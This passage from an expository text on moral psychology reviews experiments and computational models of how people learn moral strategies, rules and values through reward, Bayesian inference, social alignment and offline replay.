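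In Experiment 1 (387 participants), the share of the cost-benefit group choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last. In the rule group, the share choosing that option fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. Few participants seem to have worked out what the researchers were doing. One participant wrote that they had learned to worry less about outcomes because outcomes were so unpredictable.

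Nobody praised or corrected the participants, so this was not the social learning that Calcott and Cushman investigate in *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*. The circularity objection is weak here because participants rated outcomes, not strategies. But the experiment printed good endings in green and bad ones in red, which made them easy to judge. In ordinary life people must notice the consequences for themselves, and UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions*, the abstract of a talk by Lieder, adds that what they learn depends on whose fate they attend to.

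Participants' judgments changed less than their choices. Before each decision, they rated how morally right the proposed action was. In Experiment 1, these ratings moved in the expected direction in both groups, but the change was statistically significant only in the cost-benefit group. In Experiment 2, the change was not significant in either group, but an analysis of all the experiments together showed an overall effect.

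### Attitudes, donations and a fake gun

If people learn about strategies, the effects should extend beyond the 13 dilemmas. After the last one, participants answered a standard questionnaire about whether it is acceptable to harm some people in order to help more. The cost-benefit group was more accepting, by 0.56 standard deviations in Experiment 1, 0.42 in Experiment 2 and 0.52 in Experiment 3. The groups differed less on a second questionnaire, about commitment to moral rules, by 0.17 and 0.20 in the two experiments that compared all participants' answers.

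In Experiment 2, 380 participants also each decided how to divide £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional medical research. The researchers paid out the real money according to one randomly chosen participant's decision. The cost-benefit group gave an average of £97.70 to the first charity, and the rule group gave £86.73. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.047) in a test that looked only for a difference in the predicted direction.

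Experiment 3 had 834 participants and three such donations, and this time the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.061). One pair of charities consisted of one that sends doctors to conflict and disaster zones and one that provides health care for homeless people in Britain. This pair may have been a poor choice, because a later pilot study found that people didn't see it as a conflict between cost-benefit reasoning and a moral rule. The effect on donations did appear among participants whose earlier choices gave strong evidence of metacognitive learning.

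Maier and colleagues split Experiment 4 into two studies that looked unrelated, to rule out the possibility that participants had guessed what the researchers hoped to find and obliged them. The first study, under the name of the University of California, Los Angeles, contained the dilemmas. The second came from University College London and contained the questionnaires and two donations. The 727 people in the final sample took the second study about two hours after the first on average, although 23% of those who did both waited less than ten minutes. Metacognitive learners again differed by group in both their attitudes and their donations, so it is unlikely that the differences arose because participants were trying to please the researchers.

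Another problem remains. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but they identified the metacognitive learners from choices those people made afterwards. Someone who has always favoured cost-benefit reasoning will keep picking the successful option in the cost-benefit group, so she may look like a fast learner. She would also have given more than others to the vaccine charity even if she had never taken part. A lifelong rule-follower could also pass for a learner in the rule group. The researchers did compare their learning models with models of people who have a fixed preference, but 13 choices may be too few to distinguish the two. Comparisons between the complete groups avoid this problem, and they provide much stronger evidence of a change in attitudes than of a change in donations.

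Experiment 2 also tested whether the endings had changed people's gut reactions. Participants imagined acting in a play and doing something that looked violent but was harmless, such as pointing a fake gun at another actor's face and pulling the trigger. The two groups reported almost equally negative feelings. Maier and colleagues take this as a lack of evidence for model-free learning, but it is a poor test of whether people learn strategies that way. A model-free learner of strategies would store a value for following rules, not for pulling triggers, so she could come to rely on rules much more without feeling any worse about a fake gun. The result does suggest that 13 short stories did not change the aversions discussed by Cushman and Crockett.

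Participants' expectations did change. For two new dilemmas, they rated how likely each choice was to turn out well on a 100-point scale. The rule group rated acting on a moral rule 6 points higher than not acting, while the cost-benefit group rated it 3 points lower. The cost-benefit group rated acting on cost-benefit reasoning 8 points higher than not acting, while the rule group rated it 5 points lower. Participants seem to have learned how likely each strategy was to lead to a good outcome, but the researchers acknowledge that someone who had merely come to dislike a strategy might conclude, when asked, that it must lead to bad outcomes.

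### Why did fewer people learn about rules?

To find out what each person had learned, Maier and colleagues compared their two models with similar models of *behavioural learning*. A behavioural learner credits the outcome to her choice to perform or not perform the proposed action. If pushing the man off the ladder ends badly, she is less likely to push, and also less likely to resign from the laboratory. The table shows the estimated percentage of participants whose choices a metacognitive model explained best.

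| | Cost-benefit group | Rule group |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 89.4% | 27.9% |
| Experiment 3 | 92.5% | 35.8% |
| Experiment 4 | 85.5% | 41.9% |

The behavioural models best fitted most of the others in the rule group (67.3% of them in Experiment 2). In eight of the 13 dilemmas, someone who had learned only that acting tends to end badly would choose the rule-following option. So part of the group's apparent move towards rules may have come from learning not to act.

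Nobody has explained the difference between the groups. In every experiment, about half of the participants chose the rule option in the first dilemma, so the reason can't be that most people relied on rules from the start and had little left to learn. People who took the task seriously and found the endings plausible showed more metacognitive learning, but the groups did not differ in either respect.

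Maier and colleagues suggest that rules are harder to learn about because there are many of them. Cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy that applies to every dilemma, so each success is a further reason to use it. A participant who spares the man on the ladder may learn only that she shouldn't kill, which doesn't help her decide about stolen financial records. The fitted models could also misclassify her as having learned not to act, because "do not kill" mostly rules out actions. Repeating the experiment with the same rule at stake in every dilemma could test both ideas. If the difference between the groups then disappeared, the variety of rules would be the likely cause.

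### A runaway wagon, 125 times

Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, tried to separate the two kinds of learning with a moral version of the two-step task. In each of 125 trials, 130 participants imagined that they worked for a railway and had to direct a runaway wagon carrying explosives and pathogens. On the left track, it might contaminate a reservoir and give about 100 people a disease that kills 2% of them. On the right track, which the authorities had closed, it might kill a colleague. The researchers treated choosing left as following moral rules and choosing right as cost-benefit reasoning, since one death is fewer than the expected two. A faulty computer sent the wagon down the track participants hadn't chosen 30% of the time. Either track could then lead to harm or no harm, and the odds drifted during the experiment.

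When the computer had worked properly, participants repeated their previous choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. When it had made an error, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%. A mixture of the two kinds of learning would produce this pattern, because their effects are the same when the computer works but cancel out after an error. The fitted model gave model-based learning an average weight of 45%.

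Both effects were statistically significant but small. A good outcome multiplied the odds of repeating a choice by about 1.08, and the effect that marks model-based learning was similar, at 1.09. Participants stuck to the same track nearly nine times out of ten whatever had just happened, so most of their choices reflected a standing preference or plain repetition rather than the latest outcome. Feher da Silva and Hare's criticism of earlier two-step tasks also applies here, because people who misunderstand the computer's errors could look partly model-free. Thirty practice trials should have made such misunderstanding less likely.

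A bigger limitation is that the dilemma never changed. Someone who had learned to trust moral rules would choose the left track, but so would someone who had learned that the reservoir had been safe lately, or that pressing one key tended to turn out well. Tahmasebi and colleagues accept that they can't entirely rule out purely behavioural learning. Their experiment therefore shows that people can learn in both ways about a choice with moral content, but the evidence that people learn about strategies still comes from the 13 varied dilemmas.

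### Rules with no reason behind them

Participants in these experiments already knew the rules against killing and lying, but *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* tested whether people would adopt rules that were new to them. Kusev and colleagues told participants that kidnappers were holding two groups of hostages and would release only one. Each group appeared as a picture of a die with small human figures inside its spots. Both groups contained the same number of people, but one die had fewer spots with more people in each. Feedback of "correct" or "incorrect" taught some participants to save the group with fewer spots and others to save the group with more.

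After 30 rounds the feedback stopped, and participants made 20 further choices. In the first experiment, with 130 people, they kept following the rule they had learned. In the second, with 240 people, one group of hostages was now larger than the other. Trained participants saved the larger group 96% or 97% of the time when the rule favored it, but only 66% or 67% of the time, depending on the rule, when it favored the smaller group.

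Kusev and colleagues conclude that the wish to save more lives overrides a newly learned rule. On average it did, but learning a pointless rule about spots still led people to abandon the larger group far more often. Participants who had received no feedback saved the larger group 89% of the time in one version and 85% in the other. The more consistently participants had followed the rule during training, the less likely they were to save the larger group when the rule conflicted with doing so (correlations of −0.63 and −0.71). The wide spread of scores suggests that some people dropped the rule at once and others kept to it almost throughout.

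It is doubtful whether this was moral learning. The word "correct" was instruction rather than a reward. The number of spots made no hostage better off, and participants may have thought of the rule as part of a puzzle with a gruesome cover story. The researchers acknowledge that such abstract rules may not represent real moral ones, which people usually think have a point. The experiments do show that people can follow a rule in matters of life and death without having seen any good come of it, so someone's reliance on rules is not, by itself, evidence that rules have served her well.

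### A change of strategy or a change of morals

An ethical theory, unlike a decision strategy, states what makes a choice right. Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, explain the difference with chess. The aim is checkmate, but no player can work through every possible sequence of moves, so good players follow principles such as controlling the centre of the board, and break them when they can see that doing so wins the game. Similarly, a *consequentialist*, who thinks that the right act is the one with the best consequences, may do more good by keeping her promises than by calculating each time whether to break them. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend making decisions mainly by rules.

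Participants in the rule group could therefore have come to rely on rules while still caring only about consequences. On this interpretation, they learned that their predictions in such situations tend to be wrong. Similarly, a chess player who learns to protect her king earlier still has the same goal. In reinforcement-learning terms, the value of a strategy has changed, but the reward function hasn't. Maier and colleagues favour a similar interpretation, and suggest that even people who insist on rules regardless of the consequences may have acquired that conviction by learning from consequences.

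Chess players also learn when to break a principle, but participants couldn't learn the equivalent because each strategy either always succeeded or always failed. They could learn only which strategy to trust. Someone with good moral judgment might rely on rules when she is angry or has something to gain, and weigh consequences when she is allocating a hospital's budget. To do this, she would have to learn a separate value for each strategy in each kind of situation, which would take far more than 13 decisions.

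The questionnaire on harming some people to help more is the best evidence that participants' moral views changed as well. In one item, participants judge whether it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. They are meant to assume that the torture would work, so learning that harmful acts often succeed gives them no reason to answer differently. Yet the two groups' overall scores differed by around half a standard deviation. Either some participants had revised a moral view, or they doubted the questions' assumptions. An experimenter could check by giving both groups new dilemmas, guaranteeing the outcome of each option and asking participants whether they believed the guarantee. If the two groups still chose differently among those who believed it, participants would have learned more than how often each strategy works.

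Maier and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire may measure reliance on rules as a strategy rather than belief in an ethical theory, because people who scored high on commitment to moral rules learned from outcomes about as much as everyone else. That would be odd if high scorers thought outcomes didn't matter. This interpretation is plausible, but it weakens the researchers' claim that the experiments changed people's moral convictions, because a change in the scores would then show only that people had switched strategies. The ratings of how right each action was are a more direct measure, and they changed least. It is also unclear whether any of these changes lasted, since the longest gap before the second study in Experiment 4 was under ten hours.

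*Deontologists* hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences, and the strictest would make no exceptions. Suppose a strict deontologist leaves the man on the ladder and everyone drowns. She may rate the outcome at −90 and still be certain that she decided correctly. In the theory, the reward is her verdict on the decision, but the experimenters asked participants, "How good or bad is this outcome?" and used the answer as the reward. This may not have mattered for most participants, since 61% thought the outcomes were a good reflection of whether they had decided correctly. But with her −90 as the reward, the model would wrongly predict that she starts to abandon her rule.

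Maier and colleagues estimate that at most 5% of people are strict deontologists, because models without learning fitted best for only about that share of participants. The rule group can't support this estimate, because a strict deontologist in it would always choose the successful option and might be mistaken for a learner. The cost-benefit group is more informative, because a strict deontologist in it would have to keep choosing options that failed. Models without learning fitted best for between 2.5% and 5.4% of that group. However, participants gave up their rules in hypothetical stories, and they might hold on to them more firmly if they had to push a real man.

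Less strict deontologists can learn a good deal from outcomes. Agrawal and Danks quote an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it to help someone else would produce 1,001. Ross thinks we should keep the promise, and that only a much greater difference could justify breaking it. A follower of Ross who had seen several kept promises end in disaster might conclude that the difference is often much greater than she had supposed. She would then break promises more often, as if she were losing faith in rules, but her view of promises would not have changed. She could learn from the outcomes how much good each option does, but not how large the difference has to be before she may break her word.

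## How evidence changes moral views without reward

The people who faced 13 dilemmas learned from the outcomes of their own choices. But someone can also change a moral view before experiencing any outcome, by learning a fact about the world or finding out what other people consider wrong.

### New facts and old values

Omar sits on a town council and votes each year on a scheme that takes teenagers in trouble with the police to visit a prison. He hopes the visits will frighten them out of crime. He scores a later crime at −10 and the distress of a visit at −1. He thinks 40% of these teenagers will commit another crime if they don't visit. He expects a visit to lower that figure to 20% if it frightens them, but to raise it to 60% if the prisoners impress them.

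At first Omar believes that visits frighten 90% of the teenagers and impress the other 10%. Then he reads a study which found that visits frighten only 30% and impress 70%. The table shows each branch of his decision before and after he reads the study.

| | Before the study | After the study |
|---|---|---|
| Visit frightens, crime follows | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% |
| Visit impresses, crime follows | 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% |
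| Total chance of a crime after a visit | 24% | 48% |
| Value of a visit | −1 − 0.24 × 10 = −3.4 | −1 − 0.48 × 10 = −5.8 |
| Value of no visit | −0.4 × 10 = −4 | −4 |

Omar used to think it was right to support the scheme and now thinks it is wrong. He revised this moral view without receiving any reward, and he minds crime and distress as much as before. The change was in the kind of value that Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, traces to a causal model. If colleagues have thanked Omar for years for backing the scheme, a stored value may still make him feel good about raising his hand for it.

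Omar can't learn from the study whether it is wrong to frighten a child for the child's own good. He might look instead to what the people around him treat as wrong.

### The size principle

Children rarely hear a moral rule in full. Adults mostly tell them "no" or "don't" and leave them to work out what else the rule forbids. In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that children do this by statistical reasoning, without being aware of it.

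Suppose four-year-old Leo is trying to work out his nursery's rule about paint. The rule might forbid only spilling it, which covers 10 kinds of violation, such as knocking a pot over. Or it might also forbid letting paint spill, which adds 10 more, such as walking past a pot that is about to fall. Leo hears the staff call four things "against the rules", and in all four cases a child has spilled paint.

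All four examples fit both readings. But if every kind of violation is equally likely to come up, any particular one has a probability of 1/10 on the narrow reading and 1/20 on the broad one. The probability of all four examples is then (1/10)⁴ on the narrow reading and (1/20)⁴ on the broad one, so what Leo heard is 2⁴ = 16 times more probable on the narrow reading. By Bayes' rule, he should multiply his earlier odds by this ratio. If he began by thinking the two readings equally likely, the odds are now 16 to 1, and the narrow reading has a probability of 16/17, or about 94%.

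According to the *size principle*, when several hypotheses fit the evidence, the evidence most supports the one that allows the fewest possibilities. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a friend who secretly picks a die with between six and ten sides. If she rolls it 12 times and every number is below six, the die could have ten sides, but a six-sided die is about 460 times more likely to produce that run.

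Nichols applies the principle to other moral distinctions, including the one between intended and foreseen harm. Intended results are a subset of foreseen ones, so a learner who hears only about intended harm should favour the narrower rule. This explanation avoids a difficulty that Ayars raised for stored values, because it doesn't require intended harm to have turned out worse in the past.

The 16 to 1 ratio depends on how Leo got the examples. If the staff notice spills but never a child who walks past a wobbling pot, they would give him the same four examples under either rule. The ratio would then be 1 to 1, and he should stay at 50%. Leo also needs the concepts of causing something and breaking a rule before he can compare the two readings. The size principle doesn't explain how he acquired those concepts.

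### What people infer from a few violations

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) gave participants examples of violations of an unfamiliar rule and asked which new cases also broke it. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants who saw only examples of someone bringing about an outcome applied the rule to other acts of that kind, but not to failures to prevent the outcome. Participants applied the rule to such omissions only if some of their examples had been omissions.

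A single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to read the rule narrowly. The size principle alone can't explain this. In Leo's case, one example would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, so participants must already have expected rules to be about acts.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn this expectation from the rules they have encountered. They call it an *overhypothesis*, a belief about what rules are generally like. If Leo thinks nine rules in ten concern only acts, his odds start at 9 to 1, and one example takes them to 18 to 1, or about 95%. In their first study, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules against allowing one. Those who had learned rules against allowing were more likely to think a new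 rule also prohibited allowing. In the second study, three such rules had more effect than one. The bias could still be partly innate, but these results indicate that evidence can shift it.

People also draw conclusions about actions that no rule mentions. In the *Unspoken Rules* (2018) experiments, participants who learned only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while those who learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Participants were less likely to assume an action was allowed if it might be harmful.

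The most precise test concerns who a rule applies to. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island inhabited by two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. Participants saw four members of one group wearing something, such as a ribbon, and were told each time that this was against the rule. They then judged whether a member of the other group was allowed to wear it. The researchers varied what share of the island's population belonged to the first group.

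If that group is half the population, the calculation is the same as Leo's. Four examples favour a rule covering only that group over one covering everyone by 16 to 1, so an unbiased learner should apply the rule to the other group only 6% of the time. The table compares this learner with the adults.

| Share of the population in the first group | Unbiased learner extends the rule | Adults extended the rule |
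|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults shifted their judgments in the right direction, but far less than the principle requires. A second study tested 120 children. The seven- and eight-year-olds were also more likely to confine the rule to one group when that group was small, while the five- and six-year-olds mostly applied it to everyone.

Partington and colleagues conclude that people have a prior bias towards inclusive rules, which counts against the idea that learners automatically assume rules apply only within a tribe. But no single prior fits the adults' figures. Extending the rule 28% of the time, as in the first row, would require prior odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of an inclusive rule, while the last row requires only about 2 to 1. Perhaps many participants doubted that the experimenters had picked the four violations at random,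 which would make the size of the group less informative.

### Inferring whom other people care about

Knowing whom a rule binds doesn't tell Leo how much his sister's interests should count against a stranger's. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how people could learn this by watching others choose. In their model, a person values an outcome by

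(1 − c) × own welfare + c × the sum of (moral weight × welfare) over everyone else

where c, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about others compared with herself. The moral weight of each person comes from general principles, such as favouring relatives, members of one's group or people who return favours, or caring about everyone. If someone is both a relative and a member of the group, the weights for those principles add up. A separate term covers any personal attachment that the principles don't explain.

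Suppose Leo, now older, sees his aunt choose between doing 10 units of good for a nephew and 15 for a stranger, at no cost to herself. He considers two possibilities. If she favours family, she gives the nephew a weight of 0.8 and the stranger 0.2, so helping the nephew is worth 8 to her and helping the stranger 3. If she is impartial, both have a weight of 0.5, so helping the nephew is worth 5 and helping the stranger 7.5. Under a softmax rule with β = 0.5, she would help the nephew about 92% of the time if she favours family and 22% of the time if she is impartial.

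She helps the nephew, which is about four times more probable if she favours family, so Leo's belief that she favours family rises from 50% to 81%. A second choice of the same kind would raise it to about 95%. Because he has learned about a principle, he can predict how she would treat a cousin he has never met. In the full model, he would also expect other members of her group to have similar weights, so he would need less evidence about each of them.

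Leo now knows what his aunt values, but he still has to settle his own weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two processes. One is *external alignment*, in which he brings his weights closer to those of the people he values. He minimises the squared differences between his weights and theirs, counting each person in proportion to how much he values them. Suppose he values his mother three times as much as his teacher. If his mother gives the principle of caring about everyone a weight of 0.1 and his teacher gives it 0.5, he settles on (3 × 0.1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.2. This differs from imitation because he adopts a principle rather than copying an action. His new weights may lead him to value more people, whose weights then influence him.

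*Internal alignment* reduces the gap between how much a person values someone and how much she should by her own principles. A father who thinks little of gay people may discover that his own child is gay. He can make his principles fit his love for the child by giving less weight to his group and more to everyone. But he could also treat his child as an exception, or love the child less.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use Huckleberry Finn as an example of internal alignment. Huck comes to value Jim but still believes he was wrong to protect him. His case better fits another possibility they mention, that people may notice such an inconsistency and live with it.

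### Simulated moral change

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated 20 agents in two groups to see how these processes might change a society. The agents mostly cared about relatives and their own group. Each new generation observed the previous one, inferred that generation's weights and then settled on its own. In every generation, some agents also formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver.

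When these attachments were random, about half crossed the boundary between the groups. If 5% of agents formed one, the average weights hardly changed. At 15%, the society came to favour impartial principles after many generations, and at 25% it did so after three. When agents formed attachments mainly to those they met most often, few of the attachments crossed the boundary, and even at 25% the change took around ten generations. Without internal alignment, attachments produced little or no change, whatever percentage of agents formed them.

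External alignment could still spread the values of an impartial *moral exemplar*. An exemplar who influenced 75% of agents shifted the average more than one who influenced 25%. The shift lasted into later generations, but it grew only if the exemplar's influence continued, as it might through stories.

Impartial societies also stayed impartial when agents formed new attachments within their own group, since their principles already gave those people weight. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet effect". It applies only to affection; in a separate simulation, an agent who came to hate one member of the other group put more weight on valuing her own group and less on valuing everyone.

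The simulations show what follows from their assumptions. The modellers put the attachments in by hand, so the simulations don't explain how someone comes to care about a stranger in the first place, perhaps through reward. The timing may also be wrong for some real changes. May points out that American attitudes to gay people changed across age groups, ethnicities and denominations, so generational replacement explains little of the change. May thinks a larger factor was that people already loved friends and relatives who then came out. This fits internal alignment, but as a process that happens during adulthood.

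### Which findings favour inference over reward?

Both inference and reward learning can explain how a person learns from one example. With a learning rate of 1, a reward learner's update rule replaces the stored value with the latest outcome.

Generalising by principle doesn't rule out reinforcement learning either. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that moral knowledge made up of learned behaviours can't extend flexibly to new situations, but whether it can depends on how the learner classifies situations. If Leo has a category for "a relative needs help", one good experience with a cousin can raise the value of helping an uncle. The objection is stronger when the new situation requires a trade-off, such as between a small benefit to the uncle and a large one to a neighbour, because a stored value for helping relatives doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

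The distinction between acts and omissions fits both theories, since Cushman holds that stored values attach more readily to actions. Ayars and Nichols's finding is harder to explain with reward learning. Their participants applied a new rule to allowing an outcome as well as causing it, because of other rules they had learned, without experiencing any consequence of breaking the new rule.

The island experiment best distinguishes between the theories. All the adults heard the same descriptions of four violations, and the researchers varied only how many islanders belonged to each group. A learner who only attached a bad value to the violations she heard about should have responded the same way whatever the group sizes. Instead, participants' responses depended on the violations they might have heard about but didn't.

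*Rethinking Norm Psychology*, however, argues that reinforcement learning plays a major part in how people acquire norms. It cites experiments in which people rated faces or music and then learned whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. But agreement is also information, and the update rule can learn either a probability or a value, so these responses don't show which one people were learning.

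May suspects that testimony and reward both contribute to moral learning. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely list the exceptions. A child may learn these from experience, by telling white lies without being punished and by finding that being told one hardly hurts. Nora could have learned the rule against lying from her parents and her tolerance of flattery from her friends' smiles.

### Inference and reward in one model

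People can learn about a norm by overhearing someone else being rebuked. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 Americans about a diner who leaves a tray on the table. Participants thought a rule about returning trays was less likely after seeing this, but more likely again if an onlooker then asked the diner to return the tray. They revised their judgments without receiving any reward or punishment themselves.

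Tan and Ong compared several models of how participants reasoned. In the tray story, a model in which both rules and desires influence behaviour and a model with desires alone matched people's judgments equally well. In a similar story about litter, the model with both matched them better (a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.77 for desires alone).

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, combine inference with reward. Their simulated agents watch what others do to estimate the probability that each possible rule exists. They then reduce an action's ordinary reward by their dislike of breaking a rule, multiplied by the probability that the rule exists. Suppose a newcomer to a village values an apple from a neighbour's tree at +1 and breaking a rule at −3. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of a rule against picking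 it, taking the apple is worth 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, so she takes it. After watching several hungry villagers walk past the tree, she raises her estimate to 60%. Taking an apple is then worth 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.8, so she leaves it, though nobody has punished her.

In one simulation, a newcomer learned most of five rules within 300 steps, whereas earlier model-free learners had needed millions. The comparison favors inference, because the designers gave the newcomer a list of 68 possible rules and a reasonably accurate model of its surroundings. When all five rules were in force, only about a third of the rules the newcomer had accepted by the end were real. For instance, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is very dirty, because the river was cleaned regularly and it never saw anyone move in those conditions. It also tended to miss the real duty to pay the cleaner, because the agent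 who owed the payment had trouble catching up with the cleaner.

### From a community's rule to one's own

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan chose how much their agents would mind breaking a rule. People can infer a rule without minding whether they break it. For example, an anthropologist may learn when a village expects a man to avenge his brother but feel no inclination to avenge anyone.

Nichols holds in *Rational Rules* that representing a rule brings some motivation to follow it. This would help explain why people follow arbitrary rules, but the anthropologist represents the rule of vengeance and isn't motivated to follow it. Nichols could reply that a rule motivates only people who think it applies to them. That would leave unexplained why a child born in the village thinks the rule applies to her and a visitor doesn't. External alignment could explain the difference, because the child loves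 people who live by the rule. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that the same process would let a charismatic dictator narrow his followers' concern to their own group.

These theories might explain why people adopt a rule, but the explanation doesn't give those people a good reason to endorse it. Huck correctly inferred from plenty of evidence that Missouri condemned helping runaways. May notes more generally that what parents or society call a violation isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. In one of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, agents who began with no shared rules came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose.

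Other people's agreement can still be evidence that a rule is good, if they have noticed something the learner hasn't. Their agreement is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. If 20 villagers all took their weights from one respected elder, their agreement may be worth little more than the elder's opinion.

*Learning social rules* proposes asking what a rule is for and whether it serves that purpose. If a law gave only men the vote, the size principle would lead a child to infer its scope correctly from a few examples, and more examples of women being turned away would only make the child surer that the law excluded them. But it is hard to think of a reason for letting people vote that applies to men and not to women, so the restriction looks as arbitrary as one based on odd and even birthdays.

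## How an argument could change values and conduct

Someone who asks what purpose a men-only voting law serves has begun an argument. Her question gives her no new facts about who may vote, and she gets no reward for asking it. But it may change what she thinks of the law and even lead her to campaign against it.

Suppose Ines eats beef, and a friend gives her "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" (2004) by the philosopher James Rachels. Rachels argues that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, that factory farming causes animals great pain, and that enjoying the taste of meat isn't a good enough reason. He concludes that people should stop supporting factory farming. Ines already believed each of these premises but had never put them together. Her beliefs about what happens to cows stay the same, and she has experienced no outcome that could produce a prediction error.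 If she now eats less beef, a reinforcement-learning model has to explain how the argument had that effect.

### Instructions that distort later learning

Arguments often end in advice, which can affect how people learn from what happens next. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (2009), Doll, Jacobs and colleagues had participants choose between symbols with different probabilities of reward, and falsely told them that one symbol was the best or the worst. Participants tended to follow this instruction even when their own results contradicted it.

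Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and analysed the choices of 103 people. The symbols came in three pairs, and one symbol in each pair was correct more often than the other. Before the first round, a message recommended the worse symbol of one pair as the most likely to be correct. Over 240 rounds with feedback, participants gradually learned to go against the message, but overall they still chose the better symbol of that pair less than half the time. In a final test without feedback, they chose between the recommended symbol and another that had been correct equally rarely. The odds of their choosing the recommended one were almost five to one.

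The instruction could have distorted what participants learned or biased only their choices. Suppose an essay convinces Nora that candour is always kinder in the end, although her candid remarks turn out well (+1) and badly (−1) equally often. With an ordinary learning rate of 0.2, she would value candour at about 0 on average. If the essay distorts her learning, she might learn from good outcomes at a rate of 0.4 and from bad ones at 0.1. The average value of candour, Q, then rises to 0.6, where 0.4 × (1 − Q) equals 0.1 × (1 + Q). If the essay biases only her choices, the stored value stays near 0, but she adds a bonus of, for example, 0.6 whenever she considers being candid. With lying worth 0 and β at 3, either process makes her candid about 86% of the time.

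If Nora later found a flaw in the essay, she could drop the bonus at once and go back to being candid half the time. But a distorted value would stay at 0.6 until new outcomes corrected it, so the essay's argument would keep influencing what she does even after she had rejected it.

Doll and colleagues found that distorted learning explained their data best, and their follow-up, *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias*, reached the same conclusion. Tardiff and colleagues found that a new model, in which the instruction biases only choices, fitted their participants better. Telling participants halfway through that the instruction was false would be a more direct test than comparing model fits.

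People may believe an instruction without all their reactions following it. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* reports an experiment in which some participants were warned whenever a different picture began to signal an electric shock. Activity in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex, which help to represent value, followed the warnings, but activity in the amygdala, which is involved in responding to threats, followed only the shocks themselves.

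None of these instructions came with reasons, which are essential to an argument. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* divides advice-taking into a learned estimate of how well the teacher's advice has worked and a fixed tendency to follow advice regardless of its record. Neither depends on whether the teacher can explain the advice. Ines has Rachels's premises as well as his conclusion, so she can work out for herself what they imply about eggs.

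### Rehearsing imagined outcomes

Crockett's suggestion that people can learn from imagination comes closer to what happens when someone thinks an argument over. The computer scientist Richard Sutton described an algorithm that learns this way, *Dyna*, in 1990. A Dyna learner chooses using stored values alone, but it also learns a world model. Between choices, it recalls a situation and an action, uses the model to simulate what would follow, and updates the action's stored value as if the simulated outcome had really happened.

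Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, tested whether people learn in this way. Participants learned that one picture on a black screen led to a green screen and another led to a blue screen. They then made choices only on the black screen, where the picture leading to green paid 2 cents and the one leading to blue paid 1 cent. Nearly all came to prefer the 2-cent picture. Next, they made choices only on the green and blue screens, and found that green paid 1 or 2 cents but blue paid 10 or 25. Finally, they chose again on the black screen, without seeing what they earned.

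A learner who relied only on stored values from real experience would still avoid the picture leading to blue, because choosing it had never brought her a large payment. A perfect planner would avoid it too, because only payments on the black screen counted in the last phase. A Dyna learner would come to favour it, because simulating the move to the blue screen would raise the picture's stored value. As the table shows, participants chose it far more often after learning about the later payments than before. Some had to count tones while they learned, which left them less attention for anything else.

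| Condition while learning about later payments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no counting | 12% | 56% |
| Experiment 1, counting | 11% | 41% |
| Experiment 2, counting, 30 rounds | 13% | 33% |
| Experiment 2, counting, 50 rounds | 10% | 54% |
| Experiment 3, counting, no rest afterwards | 12% | 40% |
| Experiment 3, counting, three-minute rest afterwards | 11% | 54% |

The three-minute rest matters most for a theory of argument. Participants listened to piano music and learned nothing new, but their choices afterwards changed more than those of participants who had no rest. In a fourth experiment, participants counted tones while making their final choices. Counting should have interfered if they were working out the values as they chose, but it made no detectable difference.

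Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that other combinations of stored values and planning might produce the same results. Participants may also have used the rest period to think deliberately about the task, although that would still count as learning without new outcomes. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* adds evidence from brain scans of 24 people. Signs of replay during rest predicted how much their later choices changed. But replay can't explain every flexible choice. *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* describes a task in which people had to switch between planning one move ahead and planning two. A Dyna learner could do this only if it stored several sets of responses and could switch between them as needed.

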